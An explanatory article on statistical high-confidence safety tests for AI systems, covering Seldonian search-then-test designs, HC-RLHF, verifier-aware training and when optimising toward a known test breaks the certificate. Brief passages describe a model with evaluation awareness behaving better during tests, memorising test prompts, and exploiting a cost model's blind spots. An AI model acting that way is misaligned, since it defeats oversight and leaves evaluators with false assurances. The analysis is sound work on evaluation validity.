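# Training AI systems to pass a known safety test: when the certificate still holds

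## What a high-confidence safety test promises

Most safety tests that developers run before releasing an AI system end in a score, and someone then decides whether the score is good enough. A high-confidence safety test replaces that decision with a fixed statistical rule. The testers sample the system's behaviour, compute a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the harm it does, and pass the system only if that estimate is tolerable. Factories have long judged batches of parts in much the same way. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) built a machine learning framework on this idea in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. The framework produces what they called Seldonian algorithms, which keep the probability of returning a harmful model below a limit the user picks.

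People who train a model can read the test's rule before they start, and some training methods use it to search for a model that should pass. Whether this undermines the test depends on what the test guarantees. That guarantee is weaker than "95% confidence" suggests to most readers, though in one respect it is surprisingly robust.

### The pass rule

A candidate is a trained model submitted for the test. For a system that acts step by step, the candidate is a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The harm measure, written g, gives every candidate a number. A candidate counts as safe if g is zero or less, and unsafe otherwise. The definition of g includes the limit on tolerable harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language models and defines g as the average harmfulness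 score of a model's answers minus a tolerance τ. In a diabetes simulation by Thomas and colleagues, the candidate was a policy for insulin doses, and g was the increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the patient's existing treatment, so any increase made the policy unsafe.

Nobody can look up the true value of g. It is an average over every situation the model might meet, and the testers see only a sample. So they compute an upper confidence bound, U: a number that comes out at or above the true g with probability at least 1 − δ. The error level δ is theirs to choose, and 0.05 is a common choice. The candidate passes if U is at or below zero. If U is above zero the candidate fails, and the algorithm in UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* returns "No Solution Found", which in practice usually means keeping the old system. For a harm measure that is an average, UMass uses the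 bound

U = (sample mean) + t × s / √m

where m is the number of measurements, s is their standard deviation (how widely they scatter), and t is a multiplier from a standard statistical table that grows as δ shrinks. With few or noisy measurements U lies far above the sample mean, and a candidate that looks safe on average can still fail.

### One test worked through

In the simplest case, each trial ends in either harm or no harm. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 1% and δ is 5%. A model exactly at the limit gets through one trial without a failure with probability 0.99, two independent trials with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and 299 with probability 0.99^299, or about 0.0495. A worse model is less likely to get through. The rule "pass if 299 trials produce no failure" therefore passes a model whose failure rate is at or above the limit at most 5% of the time. With 298 trials the probability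 would be 0.05004, just above δ, which is why Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 prompts as the number that keeps false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%.

The same calculation can also turn a number of clean trials into an upper bound on the failure rate. After n clean trials, the bound at confidence 1 − δ is 1 − δ^(1/n), the formula in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009), an industrial standard for samples that contain no defects. At 95% confidence, 250 clean trials give a bound of 1.19% and 300 give 0.99%. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the formula to a simulated walking robot and finds that about 45 clean episodes support a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) gives a slightly looser shortcut, ln(1/δ)/n, which is about 3/n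 at 95% confidence. Testers therefore need about 300,000 clean trials to support a failure rate below one in 100,000 at that confidence. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites against a related standard and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Testers can also design a rule that allows some failures, but it requires more trials. Allowing one failure at the same limit and error level takes 473 trials instead of 299. Testers also need more trials if the grader misses some harmful outputs. If they know it misses a fifth of them, ASTM's correction raises the number of trials from 299 to 373.

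Readers often confuse the two percentages in the example. The 1% is the limit on how often the model may fail, and the 5% is the limit on how often the test may pass a model that exceeds that rate. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) applies a binomial test of this kind to each policy that a planner considers, and it gives the two quantities separate symbols and sets them separately. A developer could require a failure rate below one in a million and check it at 60% confidence, or allow a much higher failure rate and check it at much higher confidence.

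The 5% is also a worst case. How often a model actually passes depends on its true failure rate:

| True failure rate | Chance of 299 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 0.24% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

A model twice as bad as the limit almost never passes, but a model twice as good as the limit still fails nearly four times in five. This gives developers a strong practical reason to look for candidates that beat the limit by a wide margin.

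### What the 5% refers to

A false pass occurs when an unsafe candidate passes the test. The test guarantees that the probability of a false pass is at most δ, provided the candidate is fixed before the test data are drawn.

Chittepu and colleagues give the proof for language models. In a false pass, the true g is above zero but U is at or below zero, so U is below the true g. U is constructed to fall below the true g with probability at most δ, so a false pass also has probability at most δ.

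All of the probability here comes from the draw of the data, because the candidate model stays the same from one draw to the next. Thomas and colleagues point out that a given model either is safe or is not, so "the probability that this model is safe" can only be 0 or 1. ASTM makes a similar point about intervals, saying that confidence describes the procedure's long-run record rather than any single result. If testers repeatedly ran the 299-trial test on one unsafe model, with fresh prompts each time, it would pass in at most about one run in twenty. This does not mean that a model that passes is "safe with 95% probability", and a certificate should not say so.

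The guarantee is robust because it assumes little about the candidate. Langford's version of the theorem holds for every classifier and every distribution of examples. The only assumption he calls unverifiable is that the examples are drawn independently from that distribution. It doesn't matter whether the candidate came from careful engineering, a blind search over millions of models or a deliberate attempt to get a certificate.

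Chittepu and colleagues also tested their guarantee by experiment. They ran the procedure 30 times on a small language model with δ at 10%, resampling the data for each run, and never got an unsafe model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, so the case for the guarantee rests on the proof. If the resampled runs count as independent, the zero-failure formula puts the rate of unsafe results below 9.5% at 95% confidence, which is barely under the 10% that δ allows. Every candidate also passed, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting a model.

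### Why 36% of the passes can be unsafe

If a laboratory releases every candidate that passes a safety test, more than 5% of the released models can be unsafe even when the test passes at most 5% of unsafe candidates. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) explains the same problem in drug trials, and its numbers carry over directly. Suppose that of 1,000 candidates, 900 are unsafe and pass 5% of the time, while 100 are safe and pass 80% of the time. Then 45 unsafe candidates and 80 safe ones pass. Of these 125 models, 36% are unsafe, although the guarantee held because only 45 of the 900 unsafe candidates, or 5%, passed.

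The two figures have different denominators. The error level counts false passes among *unsafe candidates*; the laboratory wants to know about false passes among *passes*. If b is the fraction of candidates that are safe and w is the probability that a safe candidate passes, then

unsafe share of passes = δ(1 − b) / [δ(1 − b) + wb]

and nothing in the test fixes b. With half the candidates safe, the share drops to 6%. With one in a hundred safe, it climbs to 86%, the figure that Colquhoun reports for a dementia screening test with the same error rates. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, had made the broader argument about science: how far to trust a positive finding depends on the power of the study, on bias and on how many of the hypotheses in the field are true to begin with. (Colquhoun called the 36% a "false discovery rate". In *Response to comment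 by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)* he conceded that the name might have been a mistake, because statisticians already use it in work on multiple comparisons.)

That response was to *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'* (Loiselle and Ramchandra, 2015), which accepted the arithmetic but objected to the 10% base rate. Loiselle and Ramchandra asked eleven senior colleagues how often their hypotheses turned out to be right, and the average guess was about 70%. They calculated that the share of false positives falls to 5% once about 55% of hypotheses are correct. Scientists' guesses about their own hypotheses are weak evidence, and Loiselle and Ramchandra admit that the exercise is somewhat circular, but they are right that the 36% depends on the base rate. Nobody has even a survey like this for AI candidates. The base rate there also depends partly on the developer's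 choice of training method. At the same δ, a model that passes is much more likely to be safe if the method mostly produces safe models than if it mostly produces unsafe ones.

The 36% also assumes that all 900 unsafe candidates pass at the full 5% rate, which in the 299-trial test means that their failure rates are right at the limit. If they had all failed 2% of the time, about two would have passed, and the unsafe share of passes would have been under 3%. The 36% therefore applies when the unsafe candidates are clustered at the limit, which may well happen if a search trades safety for performance as far as the limit allows.

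### Knowing the rule, the data or the occasion

An optimizer, meaning a training procedure together with the people who steer it, may know the test's *rule* or its *data*, or the system it produces may be able to recognise the *occasion*, meaning that a test is under way. People tend to call all three "training to the test", but they affect the guarantee in quite different ways.

Knowing the rule means knowing the harm measure, the limit, δ, the formula for U and even the size of the test sample. UMass's algorithm uses all of this in its search. It calculates what the safety test would return if it ran on the search data, and considers only models that would pass. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes the same tactic for recommendation policies. The guarantee still holds because the proof doesn't depend on how the candidate was found, provided it was chosen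 before the test data were revealed. Langford describes a game in which a Learner tries to convince a Verifier. The Learner may know the theorem well, but must commit to a classifier before the Verifier reveals the examples.

The proof doesn't hold if the test data influenced the model. A model that has memorised harmless answers to the 299 test prompts but fails on half of all others will pass every time, so the probability of a false pass is 1 instead of the certificate's 0.05. The 0.99^299 calculation assumed that each prompt was a fresh draw on which the model fails at its usual rate, but this model never fails on the test prompts. To rule this out, Thomas and colleagues split their data into two independent parts, one for finding the candidate and one for testing it.

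A system with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, may behave better during tests than afterwards. It can then pass a test of 299 prompts that no one used in training, and the resulting bound is valid because its failure rate during tests really is below 1%. But the bound doesn't cover its failure rate in use, which could be anything. More prompts would hardly help. Kaur argues that if all the answers come from one strategic policy that the model adopts when it notices the test, then together they carry no more information about its safety than that policy does.

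### Benign and exploitative aiming

Aiming at a safety test is benign when unsafe candidates still pass with probability at most δ and the test bounds the quantity that matters in use. It is exploitative when either condition fails. These definitions depend on results, not on the developer's intentions. For example, carelessly reusing data can make a search exploitative, and a developer who thinks only about the certificate can still be aiming benignly.

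The language-model test of Chittepu and colleagues shows how one condition can hold without the other. Harmfulness scores come from a learned cost model, trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is more harmful. The prompts come from a fixed distribution, and the guarantee assumes, as they state, that this distribution stays the same after release. The guarantee therefore bounds the average learned score on prompts from that distribution. If training lowers the score by making the answers less harmful, and users keep asking similar things, both conditions hold. If training instead produces a style of writing whose harmfulness the cost model underrates, the aiming is exploitative, even though the proof is still correct and the false-pass probability for the *score* is still at most δ.

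Kaur lists what an evaluation needs before anyone can generalise from it: enough data, test inputs that represent deployment, and good behaviour that extends past the particular prompts in the test. The figure of 299 concerns only the amount of data. A test with 299,000 prompts from the same source would bring the developer no closer to meeting the other two requirements.

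## Searching for a candidate that is expected to pass

A training method that ignores the safety test will often produce candidates that fail it because, according to UMass, the candidate with the best score on the main objective is often unsafe. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a search method for reinforcement learning that takes the upcoming test into account. Later Seldonian algorithms have mostly kept that design.

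### One search, one test

The setting was a company that already runs a policy, such as a rule for choosing which advertisement each visitor sees, and has records of the results. The company wants a better policy but doesn't want to test bad ones on its customers. A new policy counts as unsafe if its average performance falls below a baseline, which in the experiments was an estimate of the existing policy's performance.

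The records come from the old policy, so they don't directly show how a new one would do. Thomas and colleagues reweight them, a technique called importance sampling. If the new policy would have taken a recorded sequence of actions twice as often as the old one, that record counts double. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the records into the search data and the rest into the test data.
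2. Use the search data to choose a single candidate, taking into account the baseline, δ and the number of test records.
3. Compute the confidence bound for that candidate from the test data.
4. Return the candidate if the bound clears the baseline. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The algorithm tests only one candidate because each additional test is another chance to pass an unsafe policy. Suppose it tested two policies on all the data and returned either one that passed. If both were unsafe, each could pass with probability δ, and the chance of at least one passing could reach 2δ. With 20 unsafe candidates right at the limit and independent tests at δ = 5%, the chance would be 64%. A search over a policy's parameters may compare many thousands of candidates.

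The error level also covers only one run of the procedure. The 2015 paper gave 2δ as the limit for k runs together. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ.

In the Seldonian preprint, Thomas and colleagues kept the split and the single test but let the user replace the baseline with any harm measure g that can be estimated from data without bias. Thomas et al. (2019) published the framework in *Science*. The framework's limit on the probability of returning an unsafe model covers the whole procedure, including the search.

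Nobody has a good theory of how to divide the data. Putting more of it in the search set improves predictions of the test result but leaves less for the test set, which loosens the bound. The preprint's regression algorithms use the same 20/80 split as the 2015 paper. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test*, a coding tutorial, uses 40/60, calls the choice arbitrary and leaves the best split as an open question. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) applies the same basic design to policies that fall back on the baseline wherever they abstain from a decision.

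### The proof with a search in it

The proof that a false pass has probability at most δ assumes a fixed candidate. Here the candidate comes from a search and depends on the search data, so the proof needs one more step.

Take any particular set of search data. The search turns it into one particular candidate. It may use the test's rule to do so, since the testers settled that rule in advance. The test data are independent of the search data, so for this candidate they are still a fresh random sample, and the proof for a fixed candidate applies. So

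Pr(false pass, given the search data) ≤ δ

whatever the search data were. The overall probability of a false pass is the average of these probabilities over all the search data that might have turned up, and an average of numbers no larger than δ is no larger than δ.

Even if a developer used the search data to hunt for the unsafe candidate with the best chance of passing, that candidate would pass with probability at most δ. (The t-based bound is only approximate when measurements are skewed, so there the proof gives approximately δ.)

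The proof no longer applies if a developer sees a candidate fail, adjusts the search and tests a second candidate on the same data, because the second candidate then depends on those data.

### What the factor of two buys

To predict the test result, the search computes the test's own bound on the search data, with one change. It keeps a candidate only if

(mean on the search data) + 2 × t × s / √n ≤ 0

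where s is the standard deviation on the search data, t is the same multiplier as in the test, and n is the number of measurements in the *test* data. The actual test has no factor of 2.

UMass Amherst's tutorial *Candidate Selection* shows how to code this. Its optimizer can't handle constraints, so the code builds the constraint into the score. A candidate that should pass gets its ordinary score, and a candidate that should fail gets −100,000 minus its predicted bound. Every predicted failure then ranks below every predicted pass, but failures closer to passing score higher, which guides the optimizer towards a pass. The 2015 algorithm does much the same. If no policy looks likely to pass, it submits the one with the best predicted bound to the test.

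A numerical example shows why the search doubles the test's margin. With 400 test measurements, a standard deviation of 1 and δ = 5%, the margin is 1.65 × 1/√400, or about 0.082. A candidate passes if its average on the test data is −0.082 or lower, so one with a true g of exactly zero passes 5% of the time. Without the factor of 2, the search would accept a candidate whose average on the search data is −0.082. Even if its true g were exactly that value, it would pass only about half the time. Doubling the margin moves the requirement to −0.165, and a candidate with that true g passes about 95% of the time.

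The average on the search data is usually too optimistic, though, because a search that compares many candidates tends to choose one that was lucky on that data (the winner's curse). *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias when a developer picks the most aggressively optimized policy that still looks safe, since this favours policies whose estimated risk is too low. The table shows how the chance of passing, for a candidate that only just meets the search constraint, depends on how far the search data understate its g.

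| Search data understate g by | Chance of passing, no padding | Chance of passing, factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 74% |
| 0.10 | 2% | 36% |

An error of 0.10 would be ordinary here. With a 20/80 split, there are 100 search measurements for 400 test measurements, and the average of 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard error of 0.10. The padding doesn't allow for this error because it depends on the size of the test set, not the search set.

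UMass calls the doubling "a hack", introduced because the search's predictions were over-confident when usefulness and safety conflicted. The preprint also has a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that assumes only that the measurements have a limited range. In that version, the prediction widens the margin by a factor of √2 instead of 2. Neither number is derived from theory, and neither needs to be, because the proof doesn't depend on the padding. In the bottom row of the table, the candidate from the unpadded search is unsafe, with a true g of about +0.018, and the test rejects it 98% of the time. A developer who pads badly wastes data and gets "No Solution Found" more often, but the test still passes an unsafe candidate with probability at most δ.

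Padding can lead the search to a less useful candidate. A candidate with a true g of −0.10 is safe and would pass nearly two times in three, but the padded search usually skips it, even if it is the most useful candidate available. The benefit is that padding keeps the search away from the limit, where unsafe candidates are most likely to pass.

The margin shrinks as the test set grows. With 40,000 measurements instead of 400, the padded requirement is only −0.016. Thomas and colleagues note in the preprint that their regression algorithms tend to select models just inside the limit when they have plenty of data. One of their experiments predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. The harm measure was the gap between the average prediction errors for men and for women, with a limit of 0.05 grade points. Ordinary linear regression, a neural network and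 a random forest all had gaps of 0.27 or 0.28 in favour of men. The Seldonian version had a gap of 0.03, but its predictions were slightly less accurate overall. When Thomas and colleagues also added a penalty for the gap to the search objective, the gap rounded to zero. A developer who wants a model well inside the limit has to build that preference into the objective, because a model gains nothing from passing the test by a wider margin.

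The Seldonian version also passed its test in all 43,303 repetitions of this experiment, but this is weaker evidence than 43,303 independent trials would be. Each repetition trained on all but one of the students, so any two training sets were almost identical.

### When the search data are few

With little search data, padding may not be enough. In the 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues describe a search that finds a policy that should perform exceptionally well and pass easily, but then fails. They addressed this by limiting how far the new policy may move from the old one. The search considers only mixtures that follow the new policy with weight α and the old one with weight 1 − α. If the old policy takes some action 40% of the time and α is 0.5, the mixture must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. A smaller α reduces the risk of choosing a policy that only looked good by chance, but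 it also limits how much the policy can improve.

The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation within the search data. It repeatedly sets part of the data aside, searches on the rest and checks the prediction on the part set aside. It doesn't use the test data, so the proof still applies. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, choosing α this way cut the data needed for a safe improvement from 900 recorded attempts to 400 under the most cautious of the three bounds tested. Another version repeats the procedure as new data come in. With δ set to 5%, it wrongly passed a policy in under 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never did so in the other two domains, a small grid world and an advertising problem.

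Prinster and colleagues also blend an old policy with a new one, but they drop the pass-or-fail verdict. They start from a policy already known to be safe and one optimized for performance. The blend may make any action at most β times as likely as the safe policy does, and the procedure chooses β using data from the safe policy. It starts with small values, which keep the blend close to the safe policy, and increases β only as long as every value along the way has an acceptable estimated risk. This prevents it from choosing a larger β whose estimated risk is low by chance when a smaller value has already failed. The procedure always returns a policy to deploy and never "No Solution Found". It guarantees that the expected rate of violations, averaged over the data that might have been collected, stays within the user's tolerance, whereas a Seldonian test limits the probability of returning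 a policy that exceeds the tolerance.

### Weighing the gain against the chance of passing

Padding reduces the prediction to a yes or no, and the search drops any candidate that doesn't clear the padded bound. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the predicted chance of passing. It studies threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is above some cutoff. For example, a hospital might refer patients above a certain risk score. A cutoff counts as unsafe if it does worse than the existing one. The search chooses a cutoff using 20% of the data, and the test uses the other 80%.

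For each cutoff, the search estimates the gain over the existing policy and how noisy that estimate would be with as many people as the test set contains. These two numbers give a probability of passing. The search then picks the cutoff with the largest product

(probability of passing) × (estimated gain)

which estimates what the developer can expect to gain, given that a failed test leaves the old policy in place.

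Suppose the test set has 400 people and δ is 5%. Cutoff A has an estimated gain of 0.17, and its measurements have a standard deviation of 2. Cutoff B has an estimated gain of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 1. Both clear the unpadded bound, so a yes-or-no rule would choose A for its larger gain. But A has only a 52% chance of passing, while B has an 83% chance. The method of Cho and colleagues multiplies each gain by the chance of passing, which gives 0.089 for A and 0.108 for B, so it chooses B.

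Choosing a single cutoff from a fifth of the data is still unstable, so Cho and colleagues also developed a version that tests several. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass and adds others with larger estimated gains, as long as all of them still look likely to pass together. The test then uses simultaneous bounds, which all hold at once with the stated probability. Each bound is a little wider than it would be for a single cutoff, which avoids the error of testing two policies at δ each. Dividing δ by the number of candidates would also work. Thomas and colleagues did this in their diabetes simulation, where the list of candidate policies was short enough that they didn't need to split the data. Cho and colleagues can use narrower bounds than this division would give, because neighbouring cutoffs treat mostly the same people and their estimates tend to err in the same direction.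 Because the bounds hold together, the developer may choose any cutoff that passed, and the algorithm takes the one with the largest estimated gain on all the data.

Cho and colleagues compared both versions with the 2015 method on two simulated problems and on records of 33,797 French job seekers, where the task was to choose which age groups should get publicly run counselling instead of a private programme. At δ = 5%, both versions passed the test more than twice as often as the 2015 method with its t-based bound on the simulated problems, and about 1.5 times as often on the job-seeker data. The better aim doesn't explain all of the improvement, because they also used a more precise estimator of the gain in the test itself. They say that much of the improvement depends on how well this estimator predicts outcomes.

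In another simulation by Cho and colleagues, every change to the existing policy would make things worse. Choosing the cutoff with the largest estimated gain, without a test, led to a harmful change more than 80% of the time. With a test, every method's error rate stayed below its guaranteed level. This guarantee is weaker than that of the most cautious version in the 2015 paper, because their bounds are exact only as the amount of data grows without limit.

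Simultaneous bounds can replace a fresh test. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses them this way for language models that produce N answers and return the one a scoring model ranks highest, where the developer must choose N from a fixed list. The safe rule is to compute simultaneous bounds on the improvement over N = 1, pick the N with the best bound, and stay with N = 1 if no bound is above zero. Because the bounds cover the whole list, the same data can be used both to choose N and to certify it. This works for a short list that the developer writes down in advance. Training a language model explores far too many candidates to list, so splitting the data is still the natural choice there.

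### A language model trained towards its own test

Chittepu and colleagues' method, HC-RLHF, applies the two-stage design to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting a language model to people's preferences. In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. HC-RLHF builds on an earlier method, Safe RLHF, which adds a cost model for harmfulness and maximizes reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. Safe RLHF has no margin for statistical error and no test at the end.

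HC-RLHF adds both. During training, the language model has to satisfy

(average cost) + K × s ≤ τ

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, τ is the limit, and

K = 4 × t₁/√B + 2 × t₂/√n

B is the number of answers in one training batch, n is the number of prompts in the safety test, and t₁ and t₂ are the usual multipliers for samples of those sizes. The first term allows for noise in the training data, which the simpler formula left out. The second is the doubled margin of the Seldonian algorithms. Chittepu and colleagues found by trial and error that the weights 4 and 2 gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness. A penalty enforces the constraint, and its weight rises while the model violates the constraint and falls when the model satisfies it.

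In practice the first term is much larger than the second. With the 4,000 test prompts and the δ of 10% that they used, the second term is 0.04. The first is about 0.93 if B is the 32 answers one processor handled at each step, and about 0.46 if B is the 128 answers handled by all four processors. The test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. The training target is therefore roughly 24 to 48 times the required margin, and a model that reaches it is practically certain to pass.

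That may well be why every candidate passed in their 30-run check of the guarantee. They ran the check on Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of their three models, with 1,000 resampled training examples per run and a limit of zero. The procedure would have produced the same 30 models without the test, so the experiment is better evidence for the pessimistic constraint than for the test.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF under increasingly strict limits, using Llama3.2-3B with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. Both methods produced a safe model at limits of 0, −4 and −7. At −9 and −12, only the HC-RLHF model was safe. This would be expected if the limit starts to bind somewhere beyond −7, because a method without a margin then produces a model close to the limit, which may fall on either side. But Chittepu and colleagues tested each limit only once, and they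 acknowledge that a single trial can't establish a failure rate.

They also compared how helpful the two methods were. When both methods gave a safe answer, HC-RLHF got the higher reward 70% of the time with Llama3.2-3B and 92% of the time with their third model, Qwen2.5-3B. A stricter constraint can't raise the highest average reward that a model can reach, so the advantage probably comes from some other difference in training, such as the optimization method. These results don't show that a wider safety margin makes models more helpful.

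The same learned cost model supplied the penalty in training, the measurements in the safety test and the verdicts on which models were safe. The experiments can therefore show that low costs carry over to new prompts, but they can't reveal harm that the cost model misses. The only outside check was by GPT-4o-mini, another language model, which judged answers to 100 new prompts. For Llama3.2-3B, it rated the HC-RLHF answer as less harmful than the Safe RLHF answer 46 times and as more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties. If the two methods were equally harmless, a lead at least this large for either method would occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

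## Two kinds of slack in a bound

The proof that a search cannot push the rate of false passes above δ requires coverage of at least 1 − δ for every candidate the search could produce. Coverage is the probability that a bound lies on the safe side of the true value.

Some bounds have conservative slack, meaning they hold more often than their stated coverage. For example, a bound with a stated coverage of 95% may hold 99.99% of the time. This slack makes some safe candidates fail the test unnecessarily. A search that reduces these failures gets more safe candidates through, and unsafe ones still pass with probability at most δ.

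Other bounds have coverage failure, meaning they hold less often than stated because one of their assumptions is false for the candidate under test. A search that finds such a candidate can get an unsafe model through the test most of the time without using the test data. A developer who only counts passes can't distinguish the two kinds of success.

### Training a network to suit its verifier

Neural network verification is a clear example of harmless aiming. A verifier is a program that tries to prove something about a network for every input in a region, for instance that no change of up to ε in each pixel of an image alters the network's answer. It computes an interval for the network's output over the whole region and passes the network if the interval lies on the right side of the decision threshold. The verifier is sound if the interval always contains every output the network can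 produce for inputs in the region. A sound verifier never passes a network that lacks the property, so it has no error level.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries an interval forward one layer at a time. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains that if the input x₀ can move by ε in each coordinate, then after a layer with weight matrix W the centre is Wx₀ and the outputs can move by |W|ε. The method does not track how the numbers within a layer depend on one another. Suppose two neurons both copy an input that lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method subtracts one interval from another and returns −2 to 2, a width that is all conservative slack. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes a similar loss at ReLU units,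 which replace negative numbers with zero, and notes that on deep networks the bounds often become too wide to prove anything.

Certified training puts the verifier's bound into the training objective, so the optimizer has to find a network that gives the right answers and keeps the computed interval narrow. In the toy example, it would move away from the subtraction, which widens the interval and achieves nothing. The certificate stays valid even though every training step optimizes against the test's exact rule, because soundness is a theorem about all networks, including those optimized to suit the verifier. With certified training, the verifier rejects fewer safe networks and still passes no unsafe ones.

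Developers usually train with a looser bound than they test with. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), they prefer interval propagation during training because it is easier to optimize, but networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more. After training, they use tighter verifiers that split the problem into smaller and smaller cases. A developer can also restrict the network's form. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) uses the fact that a layer with non-negative weights and a non-decreasing activation function takes its extreme values at the ends of the input interval. If every layer is like this, the cancelling subtraction can't occur, and two evaluations give the exact range.

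A proof in exact arithmetic may not cover the floating-point network that actually runs, since rounding can shift its outputs.

### Five hundred clean cases

Statistical bounds depend on assumptions about the data, and a candidate can violate them. The t-based bound is exact only if the sample mean follows a normal distribution. Chittepu and colleagues formally assume this in their theorem and note that it is a reasonable approximation for large samples. The approximation is poor when most of the harm comes from rare disasters.

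Suppose a policy causes a disaster with a harm of 2,000 in one case out of 1,000 and almost no harm otherwise. Its mean harm is 2, which is above the limit of 1, so the policy is unsafe. If the testers draw 500 cases, the chance that none of them contains a disaster is 0.999^500, or 61%. With no disaster in the sample, the sample mean and standard deviation are both close to zero, so U is close to zero and the policy passes. With one disaster in the sample, the sample mean is 4, U is about 11, and the policy fails. The false-pass probability is therefore 61%, although the certificate is supposed to keep it to at most 5%.

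The table compares the t-based bound with others at δ = 5%, for harms that can't exceed 2,000.

| Bound | What has to be true, besides independent cases | Upper bound on mean harm after 500 clean cases | Clean cases needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Harm stays within a known range | 109 | 6 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | Harm stays within a known range | 34 | 17,000 |
| Exact count of disasters | Every harm is either 0 or 2,000 | 12 | 5,990 |
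| Student's t | The sample mean is normally distributed | about 0 | a handful |
| Bootstrap | The sample resembles the population | about 0 | a handful |

Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of R√(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the sample mean, where R is the width of the range and n the number of cases. This margin does not depend on how much the measurements vary, so it is enormous here. The empirical Bernstein bound has a margin in two parts. The first depends on the observed variance and vanishes when that variance is zero. The second, 7R ln(2/δ)/3(n − 1), remains even then, which allows for a disaster that the sample missed. Student's t has no such term. The bootstrap draws new samples from the existing one, so it cannot produce a disaster that the original sample does not contain.

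The figure of 5,990 is also the minimum for any valid test that passes clean samples. A policy with one disaster in 2,000 cases has a mean harm of exactly 1, and it has a 5% chance of producing no disasters in 5,990 cases. A rule that accepted fewer clean cases would pass slightly worse policies too often. So about 11,000 of the 17,000 cases that empirical Bernstein requires are conservative slack, as are nearly all of Hoeffding's 6 million. The t-test requires far fewer cases than the minimum, and it looks efficient only because of coverage failure. More data reduces this failure slowly. With 5,990 cases, the t-test would accept a sample containing one disaster as well as a clean one, so it would pass a policy just over the limit about 20% of the time.

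The valid bounds on the mean require knowing that no disaster can cause a loss greater than 2,000, and a sample can't establish that limit. If nobody knows the limit, the testers are better off bounding something else, such as the frequency of disasters.

Simulations can make the t-test look safer than it is here. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous and colleagues drew samples from a skewed distribution with a long tail of high values and computed a 95% lower bound on its mean, repeating this 100,000 times for each sample size. The t-based bound was wrong less than 5% of the time with small samples, and its error rate approached 5% with larger ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout, and a bound based on a concentration inequality was never wrong. But these were lower bounds on a reward, so samples that missed the rare high values erred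 on the side of caution by making the reward look too small. If the quantity is a harm with the same skew, such samples make the harm look too small, and an upper bound on it can be too low. A standard approximation for skewed data puts the t-based upper bound's error rate at about 8.5% with 20 samples, and the disaster example is far more skewed than that distribution.

### What a search for low variance finds

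A search that predicts the result of a t-test favours candidates with little observed variation, because the predicted bound grows with the standard deviation. The training constraint of Chittepu and colleagues also favours such candidates.

A steady policy whose harm averages 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2, is safe. With 500 test cases, the t-test's margin is about 0.15, so this policy passes only if its sample mean is below 0.85, which happens 30% of the time. The disaster policy is unsafe, yet it passes 61% of the time, about twice as often.

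The search is even more likely to go wrong. If it uses a fifth of the data, or 125 cases, the disaster policy shows no disasters in 88% of such samples. Doubling the margin doesn't help, because the margin in those samples is zero. It does count against the steady policy, which would need an average below about 0.7 on the search data.

Fresh test data protect against a candidate that was only lucky on the search data. But the disaster policy produces clean results in 61% of all samples of 500 cases, not just in the search data, so the search has selected for a property that carries over to the test. The search data and test data are still independent, as the proof requires, but the premise that U covers the true g fails for this candidate.

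For the same reason, checking the bound on ordinary models is weak evidence. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 has a hidden disaster like this, and the t-based bound works well for the rest. A developer who submitted candidates at random would almost never encounter the problem, but a search that ranked all 10,000 by predicted bound would put the disaster policy at or near the top 88% of the time.

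How far this applies to language models depends on how rare the harm is. The method of Chittepu and colleagues penalizes each answer in proportion to the square of the distance between its cost and the average cost, so a disastrous answer has a large effect on training once it appears. Among the 72,000 training examples in their larger experiments, a one-in-a-thousand disaster would appear dozens of times. The danger is harms too rare to appear in the search data, because the penalty cannot act on them.

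With the empirical Bernstein bound, the same preference for low variance is harmless. To pass, the disaster policy would need about 17,000 clean cases in a row, which has a chance of roughly three in 100 million. The search can still gain by choosing lower-variance policies, because their bounds really are tighter, which removes conservative slack.

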